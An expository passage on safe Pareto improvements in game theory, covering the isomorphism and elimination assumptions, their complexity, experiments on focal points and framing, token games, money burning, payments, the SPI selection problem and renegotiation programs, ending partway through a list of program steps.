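*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses a looser wording. For each player separately, an action can correspond to any action that some isomorphism matches with it. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, any outcome can then correspond to any other, so the assumption implies nothing. In the Demand Game, the two wordings are equivalent because only one isomorphism exists between the reduced game and the unarmed one.

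### Inferring improvements from other assumptions

The 2025 paper also shows how to derive safe improvements from any set of assumptions about how play in different games is related. It uses binary constraint structures from computer science. Such a structure has variables, a finite list of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which pairs of values two variables can have together. Here the variables are games, the values are their outcomes, and the constraints are outcome correspondences.

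An assignment specifies one outcome for each game. If it satisfies every constraint, it is one way the delegates might play. G′ is a safe improvement on G if, in every such assignment, the outcome of G′ is at least as good as the outcome of G.

One of the paper's examples compares two versions of a game called the Stag Hunt, where each player can be bold or cautious:

| Version 1 | Player 2 is bold | Player 2 is cautious |
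|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is bold | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 is cautious | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |

| Version 2 | Player 2 is bold | Player 2 is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is bold | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 is cautious | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

The versions are not isomorphic, so the isomorphism assumption doesn't apply to them. But being bold is more attractive in version 2 than in version 1. Player 1 gets 1 more from being bold, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 gets 1 more from being bold if player 1 is cautious, and 1 less from being cautious if player 1 is bold. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore propose that anyone who would be bold in version 1 would also be bold in version 2, while anyone who would be cautious in version 1 might do either in version 2.

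This doesn't yet make version 2 a safe improvement. Two cautious players get 7 each in version 1, but if only player 1 became bold in version 2, they would get 1 and 3. Suppose we also assume that the players always reach a pure Nash equilibrium. Each version has two of these, one where both players are bold and one where both are cautious. The remaining possibilities are:

| Version 1 | Version 2 |
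|---|---|
| Both bold (8, 8) | Both bold (9, 8) |
| Both cautious (7, 7) | Both cautious (7, 7) or both bold (9, 8) |

Nobody does worse in version 2, so it is a safe Pareto improvement under these assumptions.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find the extra assumption questionable in games with several equilibria. It would rule out a crash in Chicken and war in the Demand Game, so the parliaments in the Demand Game would gain nothing from the new instructions.

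### When simple rules are enough

The Stag Hunt example links correspondences in a chain. Another useful rule is intersection. If two arguments each limit a game's outcome to a certain set, the outcome must be in both sets. A computer can apply such rules to every group of three games until they yield nothing new, and this takes only polynomial time.

These rules can fail to yield conclusions that the assumptions imply. Suppose four games can each end in a red, green or blue outcome, and no two end in the same colour. These assumptions contradict each other, because there are only three colours. But any three of the games can end in different colours, so the contradiction can't be derived with rules that apply to only three games at a time. Oesterheld and Conitzer credit this example to Montanari and adapt it to construct consistent assumptions that imply a safe improvement that can't be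 derived with the rules.

Deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is provably co-NP-complete in general, even if the games are small. A single assignment that obeys the assumptions and gives a worse outcome is enough to refute a claimed improvement. No known method can quickly confirm every true improvement.

The rules do find every safe improvement if the assumptions are "max-closed". This means that each game's outcomes can be ranked so that whenever a correspondence allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The elimination assumption, the looser isomorphism assumption and both assumptions in the Stag Hunt example satisfy this condition in any combination. A computer can therefore find all the safe improvements they imply within a given list of games in polynomial time. Finding an SPI through changed instructions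 remains NP-complete because the principals must search a vast number of possible replacement games instead of a short list.

### How much a deviation costs

Real delegates may not satisfy the assumptions exactly. In the Demand Game, we can calculate how far they can depart from them before a country loses on average. Suppose that by default Aliceland's army demands the desert with probability a and Bobbesia's with probability b, independently of each other. Aliceland's average payoff is then

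1 + a − b − 6ab.

If the leaders demand the desert with probabilities a′ and b′ in the unarmed game, its average payoff there is

1 + a′ − b′.

If the commissions behave as before, Aliceland gains 6ab, the average harm from the wars it avoids. It loses only if Bobbesia's probability of demanding the desert rises by more than 6ab relative to Aliceland's. In the mixed equilibrium, 6ab is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. If both probabilities rise equally, neither country loses on average.

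The margin disappears if war was unlikely to begin with. If Aliceland's army was certain to demand the desert and Bobbesia's was certain to refrain, any aggression by Bobbesia's commission reduces Aliceland's payoff. So a parliament that expects to win has the most reason to doubt the isomorphism assumption.

### Labels and context

One objection to the isomorphism assumption is that players also respond to information that the payoffs leave out. For example, a custom about which car has priority can settle a game of Chicken by creating what Schelling called a focal point. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as part of the description of the game. The assumption would then either not apply where context matters or require the principals to translate the context along with the actions. They do not formalise this and assume that no context affects the delegates' decisions.

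Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, represent the information in a game's frame, meaning the way the game is presented, by a symmetry structure consistent with the payoffs. Roughly, this structure describes which actions the presentation leaves interchangeable. One could then call two games equivalent only if their frames match as well as their payoffs.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how much labels matter by having two players separately choose X or Y and paying them only if they matched. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, report that when a match paid each player $5, 76% chose X. Two randomly paired players would therefore match 64% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

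Crawford and colleagues then made the payoffs slightly unequal, so that each player earned $5 from a match on one letter and $6 from a match on the other. Only 33% of the players in one role and 61% in the other chose X, for a matching rate of 46%. The two games are not isomorphic, so the change in play doesn't contradict the assumption. It does suggest that principals should copy the payoffs exactly, since a one-dollar difference was enough to cause it.

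The result also weakens the objection about labels, because a simple label had much less influence when the players preferred different matches. Safe Pareto improvements matter most when players' interests conflict.

### The name of the game

More meaningful labels can have a large effect even when interests conflict. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students, Israeli pilots and the pilots' instructors play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some played it as the "Wall Street Game" and others as the "Community Game", with the same actions and payoffs. According to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), people were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name, and most ended up with fewer points.

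The game's name affected both the players' first moves and their play over the whole game, much more than people had predicted. Because the two groups were playing the same game, this is evidence against the isomorphism assumption. Cooperation in a repeated game doesn't contradict the elimination assumption.

*Who cooperates in repeated games* cites several other studies in which framing or priming changed behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma and related games. It also cites one in which framing had less influence on how much people gave in the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other makes no choice. This may be because names change what players expect of each other. If so, Bobbesia's commission might become more aggressive in the unarmed game simply because it expects Aliceland's commission to be more timid there.

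The parliaments could try to preserve the context by describing the unarmed game in the same words as the original. But the commissions would still know that no soldiers could die. If their members care about soldiers' deaths as well as their pay, contrary to Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption, the two games are not isomorphic for them, even if the payment tables match.

### Rescaled payoffs

Parravano and Poulsen tested whether multiplying all the payoffs changes how people play. Their 288 students each made a single choice between A and B. As in the earlier experiment, players earned money only by matching. Each version of the game had 48 players, divided equally between the two roles:

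| Payoffs for matching | Players who chose A | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 each | 85% | 75% |
| £5 each | 83% | 72% |
| £15 each | 98% | 96% |
| £0.50 and £0.60 | 54% in role 1, 46% in role 2 | 50% |
| £5 and £6 | 50% in role 1, 42% in role 2 | 50% |
| £15 and £18 | 46% in role 1, 54% in role 2 | 50% |

With equal payoffs, players matched significantly more often when £15 was at stake than with either smaller amount. Risk aversion can't explain this. Either both players win the prize or neither does, so the three versions are isomorphic however the players value money.

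The result conflicts with Oesterheld and Conitzer's original wording, which requires delegates who match in one version of the game to match in the others. The looser wording allows the result, but only because swapping A and B leaves the game unchanged, so any outcome can correspond to any other.

With unequal payoffs, the stakes had no significant effect. This is encouraging for disputes like the Demand Game, but the evidence is weak because there were only 24 players in each role. The share choosing A would have had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points between two versions to be statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a shift of 17 points, which would be enough to cancel the average gain in the Demand Game's mixed equilibrium.

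Adding a constant to every payoff can change how people play if it turns gains into losses. Feltovich (2011), in *The Effect of Subtracting a Constant from all Payoffs*, had people play two versions of Hawk–Dove (another name for Chicken) whose payoffs differed only by a constant. One version had some negative payoffs and the other had none. He called the results the strongest evidence he knew of that people treat losses and gains differently in games.

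Wen, Masschelein and Ratan (2022), in *Loss Aversion in Asymmetric Anti-Coordination Games*, exposed only one player in Hawk–Dove to a possible loss. This changed that player's behavior, but the researchers found no evidence that the other player anticipated the change. Such one-sided shifts are the kind that can make an SPI harmful to a principal.

A defender of the assumption can reply that it concerns how much players value each outcome, not amounts of money. If people give extra weight to losses, two tables of monetary payoffs that differ by a constant don't represent isomorphic games. The principals can also avoid the problem by not turning gains into losses. In the Demand Game, the SPI gives the commissions the same numbers as before. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 2's payoffs rise by 1, but they were already positive.

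### What experience might change

Parravano and Poulsen let each student play only once, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds. They had expected higher stakes to make people think harder about how to coordinate. An expert commission would presumably think hard whatever the stakes, so the effect Parravano and Poulsen found with equal payoffs may be limited to inexperienced players. The failure to anticipate an opponent's loss aversion might also disappear with practice.

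The effect of a game's name is a greater threat to the assumption. It persisted over repeated play, so confusion on the first move alone does not explain it. Using context can also be reasonable, because when the payoffs leave several equilibria open, a skilled player should look for any cue that the other player is likely to notice. More experienced delegates might therefore respond to context more than the students did.

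Principals can benefit from knowing how their delegates use context. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that context might justify correspondences that nobody could infer from the payoffs. For example, if both commissions always gave way to the country with the older claim, the parliaments could expect them to do so in the unarmed game too, even if its payoffs did not exactly match those of the original game.

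## Token games and promises that can be checked afterwards

The improvement in the Demand Game also requires each parliament to know what the other country's commission really wants. Suppose Aliceland publicly adopts the new instructions but privately tells its commission that a clash between the leaders would be harmless. The commission then always demands the desert, because demanding it is dominant under Aliceland's real payoffs. Bobbesia sees only a leader demanding the desert, which the agreement allows. By contrast, everyone would notice if Aliceland broke the ban on armies.

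*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, looks for SPIs that need only ex post verifiable commitments, which are promises whose breach the other players or an outside observer can detect by watching the game. Enforcement through courts or reputation works only when someone detects the breach, so almost any outside enforcement needs promises of this kind. The principals can also play the changed game themselves instead of using delegates, even though nobody can inspect their motives. The elimination and isomorphism assumptions then apply to the principals.

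### Giving up actions

The simplest such promise is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice, who is a lawyer, can also hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible. Whatever Alice demands, loopholes give her more, so she uses them by default and Bob insists on a simple contract. The two then face these payoffs, with Alice's first:

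| | Bob: low | Bob: medium | Bob: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: low | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Alice: medium | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Alice: high | 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Alice promises all their friends that she won't use loopholes, and the damage to her reputation from breaking the promise would outweigh anything she could gain. Bob then has no reason to insist on a simple contract. With a flexible contract and no loopholes, every payoff in the table rises by exactly 1. The new game is isomorphic to the old one, so Alice and Bob should make the same demands as before and each get 1 more. Alice needs no promise from Bob in return. But in the paper's payoff table, Bob is indifferent between the two kinds of contract once the loopholes are gone, so strict dominance doesn't lead him to choose the flexible one, though it would if he benefited even slightly from flexibility.

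Disarmament can't change the payoffs of the remaining actions, so it works only if those payoffs already have the right structure. They don't in the Demand Game, so banning armies wasn't safe without also changing the commissions' payoffs.

Checking whether a proposed disarmament is an SPI is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks are identical apart from the labels on their points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this problem, but most researchers believe it is easier than the NP-complete ones. The result holds even if there are only two players and one of them gives up a single action. The proof builds a larger game around any two games. The larger game reduces to the first by default, and to the second with slightly higher payoffs after the disarmament. The disarmament is therefore an SPI exactly when the two games are isomorphic.

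Deciding whether a game has a disarmament SPI is NP-complete, even if only one player disarms. If the players can give up no more than a fixed number of actions, there are far fewer combinations to check, and the problem is again only as hard as graph isomorphism.

### The Seaway Dispute

Token games let the players change the payoffs without changing what anyone wants. The players promise to act in the base game according to the result of a token game, which they play first by choosing between labels that mean nothing in themselves.

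*Promises Made, Promises Kept* illustrates this with two countries on either side of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country claims either the full seaway, including the part in the other's territory, or only the disputed part. It asserts its claim by making an announcement or by sending its navy:

| | Full, announcement | Full, navy | Part, announcement | Part, navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
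| Full, announcement | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Full, navy | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Part, announcement | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Part, navy | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If only one country claims the full seaway, international outrage helps the other. Claiming the disputed part by announcement therefore strictly dominates both ways of claiming the full seaway. Removing the dominated strategies leaves the bottom right corner of the payoff matrix, which has the structure of Chicken. If both countries use their navies, they go to war, while a country that uses its navy wins against one that only makes an announcement.

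Suppose each country expects to win and get 5. No outcome of the full game gives them more than 7 in total, so no agreement on a single outcome, or on a lottery over outcomes, can satisfy both. They can still agree on a token game. Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and both turn their papers over at the same time. They then act as follows:

| What the countries write | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | How they produce the token payoffs |
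|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | (8, −1) and (−1, 8) with probability 0.4 each, (2, 2) with probability 0.2 |
| Only country 1 writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | (8, −1) with probability 2/3, (−1, 8) with probability 1/3 |
| Only country 2 writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | (−1, 8) with probability 2/3, (8, −1) with probability 1/3 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | (2, 2) and (−10, −10) with probability 1/2 each |

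Each default payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, which moves it 40% of the way towards 5. The token game is therefore isomorphic to the reduced game, and the countries should write what they would otherwise have done. No payoff falls, so the token game is an SPI. (A preprint of *Promises Made, Promises Kept* has −5.5 where both write "navy", which doesn't fit the formula. The published version has −4.)

The improvement comes from the outcomes (8, −1) and (−1, 8), which the countries would never reach by default. Each has a total payoff of 7, higher than that of any outcome in the reduced game. If the countries would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, in which each sends its navy with probability 3/13, the token game raises each country's average payoff from about 1.5 to 2.9 and cuts the chance of war from 5.3% to 2.7%.

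The countries promise to fight half the time when both write "navy" because the harm from a clash has to stay in proportion to the other payoffs. If they promised never to fight, writing "navy" would be less risky than sending a navy is by default, and they might write it more often.

An observer can check every step. Cryptography can replace the pieces of paper, and a public source of randomness can settle the lotteries. The countries could also combine random bits that each submits, much as Kalai and colleagues' devices add two random numbers. But if the lottery selects war, both countries would rather ignore it. Neither will complain about a breach, so an outsider would have to hold them to the promise. If the countries expect to be able to break the promise, the token game no longer has the same structure as the original.

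### Which games have a token SPI

For two players, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* shows exactly when a token SPI exists. An outcome is unimprovable if no other outcome of the full game, and no lottery over outcomes, is better for one player without being worse for the other. A token SPI can't change either player's payoff at an unimprovable outcome, because raising one would lower the other.

This restricts the other payoffs too, because isomorphism requires each player's token payoffs to be a straight-line function of the default ones. If such a function leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, so no token SPI exists when the reduced game has two unimprovable outcomes with different payoffs. If the reduced game has no unimprovable outcomes, a token SPI always exists, since the players can move each player's payoffs a small step towards that player's maximum.

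Suppose exactly one of several outcomes is unimprovable. A token SPI exists if that outcome gives each player either their highest or their lowest payoff in the reduced game. None exists if it gives both players a payoff somewhere in between. If only one player's payoff is in between, none of that player's payoffs can change, so the token game has to raise only the other player's payoffs.

Ordinary Chicken has no token SPI, because (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both unimprovable. The Demand Game has none either, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) are also unimprovable. The new instructions in the Demand Game worked only because the commissions treated a harmless clash as a war, whereas principals who play for themselves know that it is harmless.

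For any number of players, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a token SPI exists by using linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

If the players have no lottery that they all trust, each token outcome has to stand for a single outcome of the base game. Two points determine a straight line, so an algorithm can try every way of matching a few default payoffs with available ones and check whether the resulting lines also match the remaining default payoffs with available ones. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players, and only slightly longer than polynomial time in general. The problem becomes NP-complete if the description of the game is much shorter than its full payoff table, for example because it lists only the nonzero payoffs.

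### Token games with assigned payoffs

Oesterheld and Conitzer had already proposed a more powerful token game, in which delegates choose the tokens and the principals can assign the tokens payoffs that differ from the real ones. In the Demand Game, the parliaments could tell their commissions to choose between the tokens "demand" and "refrain" as if they were commanding armies, and to value the outcome where both choose "demand" at −5. If both commissions do choose "demand", both armies actually refrain, and each country gets 1. The other outcomes stay the same.

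The same method works in ordinary Chicken. The drivers' chauffeurs choose tokens as if they would crash if both chose "dare", but the drivers have agreed that both cars will swerve in that case. Because the delegates' payoffs don't have to match the real ones, the principals can replace any outcome that can be improved and leave the rest unchanged. But nobody can tell from the outside whether a chauffeur really treats a harmless outcome as a crash.

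Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that the extra coordination must not change what the original outcomes are worth. This condition could fail in Chicken, where a driver who dares wins admiration for accepting a serious risk. If everybody knows the cars will never collide, the admiration may disappear.

Even these token games can't safely achieve every improvement. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two delegates play a game like Chicken whose outcomes include (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each delegate also has a third action, which strict dominance rules out, and both principals would get 3 if both delegates used it. Suppose the delegates reach (4, 0) and (0, 4) equally often by default, so each principal gets 2 on average. Ordering both delegates to use the third action would raise that average to 3, but a principal who would have got 4 would lose 1. Since (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both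 Pareto optimal, any safe change has to leave them as they are, and the average stays at 2.

The Demand Game doesn't have this problem. Once the countries have only the two armed actions, an SPI of this kind can achieve any average improvement they could agree on. All the peaceful outcomes have the same total payoff, so always replacing war with one of them gives the countries the largest total they could share.

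### Acting on a revealed default

Sometimes a player's default will become visible, for example when everyone knows that the player intends to copy a public figure or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* considers players who commit to act on such a default once it is known.

In ordinary Chicken, the drivers could promise that both will swerve if both would have dared, and that otherwise they will do what they would have done anyway. This turns the crash into (3, 3) and changes nothing else. They don't need the isomorphism assumption, because they observe the default directly rather than inferring it from another game. An SPI of this kind exists whenever the reduced game has at least one improvable outcome, and a computer can check this in polynomial time. According to the preprint of *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, these commitments are exactly as powerful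 as Oesterheld and Conitzer's token games.

The default has to be credible, though. Once the crash is harmless, daring gives a driver 3 rather than the 1 she would get by swerving if the other driver dares, and 5 rather than 3 if the other driver swerves. A driver who could still choose her "default" would therefore always dare. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* instead puts such promises into programs and calls this renegotiation. If all the players submit such programs, the programs compute what their default versions would do and replace an inefficient outcome with a better one.

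One player can also make such a promise alone. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 1 could promise not to steal and to work on whichever project she would have chosen by default. Player 2 then faces the same choice as when player 1 changed her robot's payoffs, so the result is the same. Player 1 doesn't need to change any payoffs here because her default already determines which project she works on.

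Once her default is known, others can also check that she has kept her promise. The argument needs its own versions of the elimination and isomorphism assumptions, because player 2 now responds to a promise as well as a game. Deciding whether a game has a unilateral SPI of this kind is NP-hard, even with two players.

### Burning money and paying each other

Sauerberg and Oesterheld later extended token games to players who can also make promises about money. Such promises help in the version of Chicken where driver 2 can concede, which gives driver 1 a payoff of 8 and himself 0. Strict dominance rules out conceding by default, but the drivers can still use it in a token game:

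| What the drivers write | Default payoffs | Token game with burning | Token game with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −9, −5.5 | −2, −2 |
| Only driver 1 writes "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Only driver 2 writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 3, 3.5 | 4, 4 |

Without money, this game has no token SPI. The outcome (1, 5) is unimprovable, and 1 lies between driver 1's best and worst payoffs, so none of her payoffs can change. A token game could therefore help only driver 2, who would have to get more than −9 after a double "dare" while driver 1 still got −9. But only the crash gives driver 1 −9, and it gives driver 2 −9 as well.

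The drivers can get around this by burning money, which means destroying something they value without giving it to anyone. If both choose "dare" in the token game, they both swerve and get 3 each. Driver 1 then burns 12 and driver 2 burns 8.5, which leaves them with −9 and −5.5. The burning keeps daring as risky for driver 1 as it was before, so she has no reason to dare more often. This token game leaves her no better or worse off.

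Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a game related to Rock–Paper–Scissors. At one point, the players need to turn (4, 0) into (5, 0) but cannot raise player 1's payoff without raising player 2's. They choose an outcome worth 5 to each, and player 2 burns his 5, which leaves him with 0, as he would have had by default.

In two-player games, burning makes an SPI possible if the reduced game has no unimprovable outcomes. It also does so if all the unimprovable outcomes have the same payoffs and a player whose payoffs vary gets their highest payoff in those outcomes. If a game has no token SPI without burning, burning can help only one of the two players.

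Both drivers can gain if they can pay each other. The last column of the table follows the formula 0.5v + 2.5. When only driver 1 writes "dare", driver 2 concedes, giving (8, 0), and driver 1 pays him 3. When both write "swerve", driver 2 also concedes, and driver 1 pays him 4. When both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Unlike the payments in earlier sections, these raise the payoffs without changing the players' incentives.

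With payments, only the total matters, because the players can divide it as they like. A token SPI therefore exists whenever no outcome of the reduced game reaches the highest total in the full game. Here the highest default total is 6, while conceding gives a total of 8. If some outcomes reach the highest total, a token SPI requires one player to have the same payoff in all of them. This payoff must be that player's highest or lowest, and the player must have at least one other payoff. These conditions hold for any number of players.

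Payments can help even when the players have no dominated actions. Suppose driver 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when she alone dares, and driver 2 can't concede. Then (6, 1) has the highest total payoff, 7, and gives driver 1 her highest payoff. The drivers can raise her payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2 and leave driver 2's unchanged. For example, if only driver 2 writes "dare", driver 1 dares, driver 2 swerves, and she pays him 4, so they get (2, 5) instead of (1, 5). The theory assumes that players can pay any amount and that a payment is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the payer.

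Linear programming can find SPIs with burning or payments in polynomial time. It can also search for the best one by many standards, such as the largest total gain or the largest gain for the player who gains least.

### Selling the risk to an outsider

In ordinary Chicken, paying each other doesn't help, because (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) all have the highest possible total, 6. The total in a crash is 24 lower, but the drivers can't keep any of that 24 without making it less risky to dare, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that they sell it.

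The drivers create a security, a contract that entitles its holder to 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. Before play, they sell it to an outside bettor and split the price equally. If both write "dare", they swerve in reality and get 3 each, but each then pays the holder 12 and is left with −9, the same as in a crash. In every other case, they do what they wrote. Each driver's payoff is therefore the default payoff plus half the price, whatever happens.

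A bettor who expects the drivers to play the mixed equilibrium believes that both will write "dare" with probability 1/36, and so values the security at 24/36 = 2/3. If the bettor pays 2/3, each driver gains 1/3, and their combined average payoff rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest possible in this game. Even a driver who is certain that she would have got 5 by default gains 1/3.

The arrangement is like insurance in reverse. The drivers receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out when things go badly. It is an SPI for them but an ordinary gamble for the bettor, who has to estimate probabilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't think this is a problem, because the bettor has no stake in the game and so no reason to misrepresent those estimates. The bettor will also insist on being paid, whereas no one does so when the promise is to burn money.

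The sale must not affect how the drivers play, and this requires three assumptions:

- **No earlier commitments:** before the sale, the drivers commit only to the token game. Otherwise they could raise the price by committing to dare.
- **No influence:** the bettor's only contact with the drivers is buying the security. A bettor who gets 24 from a double "dare" would like to bring one about.
- **No learning from the price:** the drivers don't change their beliefs about each other because of what the bettor pays. They can ensure this by leaving the money in escrow and keeping the price secret until they have played.

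An SPI exists in almost every game if some bettor thinks that every outcome of the reduced game is possible and will pay at least a little for any chance of profit. The only exceptions are games where all outcomes of the reduced game have the same total and no eliminated outcome has a higher one. If the bettor pays the full expected value, the players' expected total under the bettor's probabilities equals the highest total in the game. Competition between bettors with the same beliefs could lead to this price.

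If nobody will estimate the probabilities, two groups of players in separate games can swap securities, with each group paying the other what it would have paid a bettor. Nobody loses from the swap, and each group gains whenever the other's game goes badly.

### How often each method works

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, 350,000 in all, show how much these promises add. They drew each payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. For each method, they recorded whether an SPI existed and how much the best one raised the players' total payoff, on the assumption that all outcomes of the reduced game were equally likely:

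| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Agreeing on one outcome or lottery, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Changed instructions | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Changed instructions, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token games | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token games, with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token games, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

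Token games with payments produce an SPI far more often than the other methods, but in 71% of the games where they do, only one player can gain. Both can gain in 13.3% of all games, not much more than the 12.1% for changed instructions with payments. A player who can't gain has no reason to object to an SPI, but no strong reason to help set one up either. Adding burning to plain token games raises the share of games with an SPI by 1.6 percentage points, and only one player gains in each of these extra games.

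The results were broadly similar when the payoffs came from a normal distribution. Also deleting actions dominated by random mixtures raised the share for token games with payments to 51.6%. Stronger elimination doesn't help when it leaves only an outcome that is already best for both players.

### How hard the choice is

A game often has many SPIs, and the players have to settle on one. In the Seaway Dispute, the original token game turns a default payoff of v into 0.6v + 2, but the countries could instead use one that adds 1 to every default payoff. Both are feasible SPIs. If the countries expect the mixed equilibrium, each gains about 1.4 from the original token game and 1 from the alternative. But a country that is sure of a default payoff of 5 gains nothing from the original and 1 from the alternative.

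Sauerberg and Oesterheld used the random games to estimate how difficult this choice is. They first counted how often the two players' favourite SPIs differed. For the games where they did, they measured how much of a player's largest possible gain remained if the other player's favourite won. They also measured how much each player kept under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximises the product of the two gains:

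| Method | Favourites differ (among games where both can gain) | Gain kept if the other's favourite wins | Gain kept under the Nash compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | 3% | 46% | 82% |
| Changed instructions, with payments | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| Token games | 39% | 15% | 68% |
| Token games, with burning | 39% | 14% | 68% |
| Token games, with payments | 63% | 9% | 62% |

Changing the instructions leads to the least conflict, partly because it can only rearrange existing outcomes and so offers fewer options. Payments make the choice harder with either method because they let the players shift gains between themselves.

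These figures probably understate the difficulty, because they assume that each player knows what every SPI is worth to the other. In practice, an SPI's value to a player depends on how that player expects the base game to go. Those expectations are private, and players can exaggerate them, as with the two parliaments.

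## Why each party would adopt an improvement, and which one

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves every principal at least as well off once all have adopted it. But each principal decides separately whether to adopt it, and a game often has several SPIs that favour different principals.

### The selection problem

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the difficulty of choosing between SPIs the SPI selection problem. It doesn't arise in the original Demand Game, which has only one SPI that changes anything, so they imagine a variant that gives both countries an extra unarmed action. This action works like sending the leader to demand the desert, except that if both countries use it, Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert.

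In the later draft of their paper, which describes this variant, war gives each country −3 instead of −5. The parliaments can now replace war in two ways. Under the original SPI, a clash gives each country 1. Under the new one, a clash leads to annexation, which gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0. Both countries prefer either SPI to war, but Aliceland prefers the new SPI and Bobbesia prefers the original.

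Suppose each parliament names one SPI, and the commissions play the original game if the parliaments name different ones. Whenever the commissions would have gone to war, the countries gain the following amounts compared with war (Aliceland's gain comes first):

| | Bobbesia names the even outcome | Bobbesia names annexation |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland names the even outcome | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Aliceland names annexation | 0, 0 | 5, 3 |

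This is another game with two pure equilibria, and the countries disagree about which is better. In its mixed equilibrium, they name different SPIs just over half the time, and the war then goes ahead. However, a country loses only 1 by settling for the other side's SPI, and at least 3 if they fail to agree.

A principal may not know which SPI it prefers. If one SPI mainly makes war less harmful and another mainly improves peaceful outcomes, the better choice depends on how likely war is. The parliaments turned to SPIs to avoid having to estimate that likelihood.

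*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) describes the same problem for two parties who want to replace a war over territory with a lottery. One party might accept only a lottery whose odds match its chance of winning the war, while the other insists on even odds.

### Accepting the other side's choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a principal can benefit without solving the selection problem. It can tell its delegate to accept any SPI the other principal demands, as long as no further SPI would improve on it. Bobbesia would then accept annexation and get 0 instead of −3 whenever the commissions would otherwise have gone to war.

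But an opponent who expects a principal to comply will always demand its own favourite SPI. The compliant principal gains nothing if that SPI helps only the opponent, as often happened with token games and payments in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games. The principals also need a rule for when both are compliant and neither names an SPI, although Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a lesser problem.

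They also suggest that focal points could help. The reduced Demand Game is symmetric, so both countries might expect a symmetric SPI, here the even outcome. But Aliceland could argue that the extra action makes the full game asymmetric in its favour.

### Players who have beliefs

An SPI is better than the default, but a principal may have other options. Aliceland's parliament, for example, might expect to do even better by ordering its army to demand the desert. Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans, suggests closing it with an SPI that improves on any strategy a player might start from.

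DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé attempted this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Unlike the two parliaments, each player in their program games assigns probabilities to the programs the other might submit and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff. When every player does this, their programs and beliefs form a subjective equilibrium. This is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium because the beliefs can be wrong.

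Players with wrong beliefs can still crash in Chicken. Suppose driver 1 thinks that driver 2 has probably submitted the program "Swerve if the other program is 'always dare'; otherwise dare." Her best reply to that program is "always dare", which gives her 5. If the only other program he might have submitted is "always dare", it is still her best choice as long as she thinks the first program is more than 5/7 likely. If driver 2 has the same beliefs about her, both submit "always dare" and get −9.

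### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation function replaces each outcome of the base game with one that is at least as good for every player, and in at least one case better for someone. For example, it could replace a crash with (3, 3) and leave the other outcomes as they are.

A renegotiation program combines such a function with a default program, which can be any program the player might otherwise have submitted. It has these steps:

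1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and stop.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the functions give the same result, play this player's part of it.
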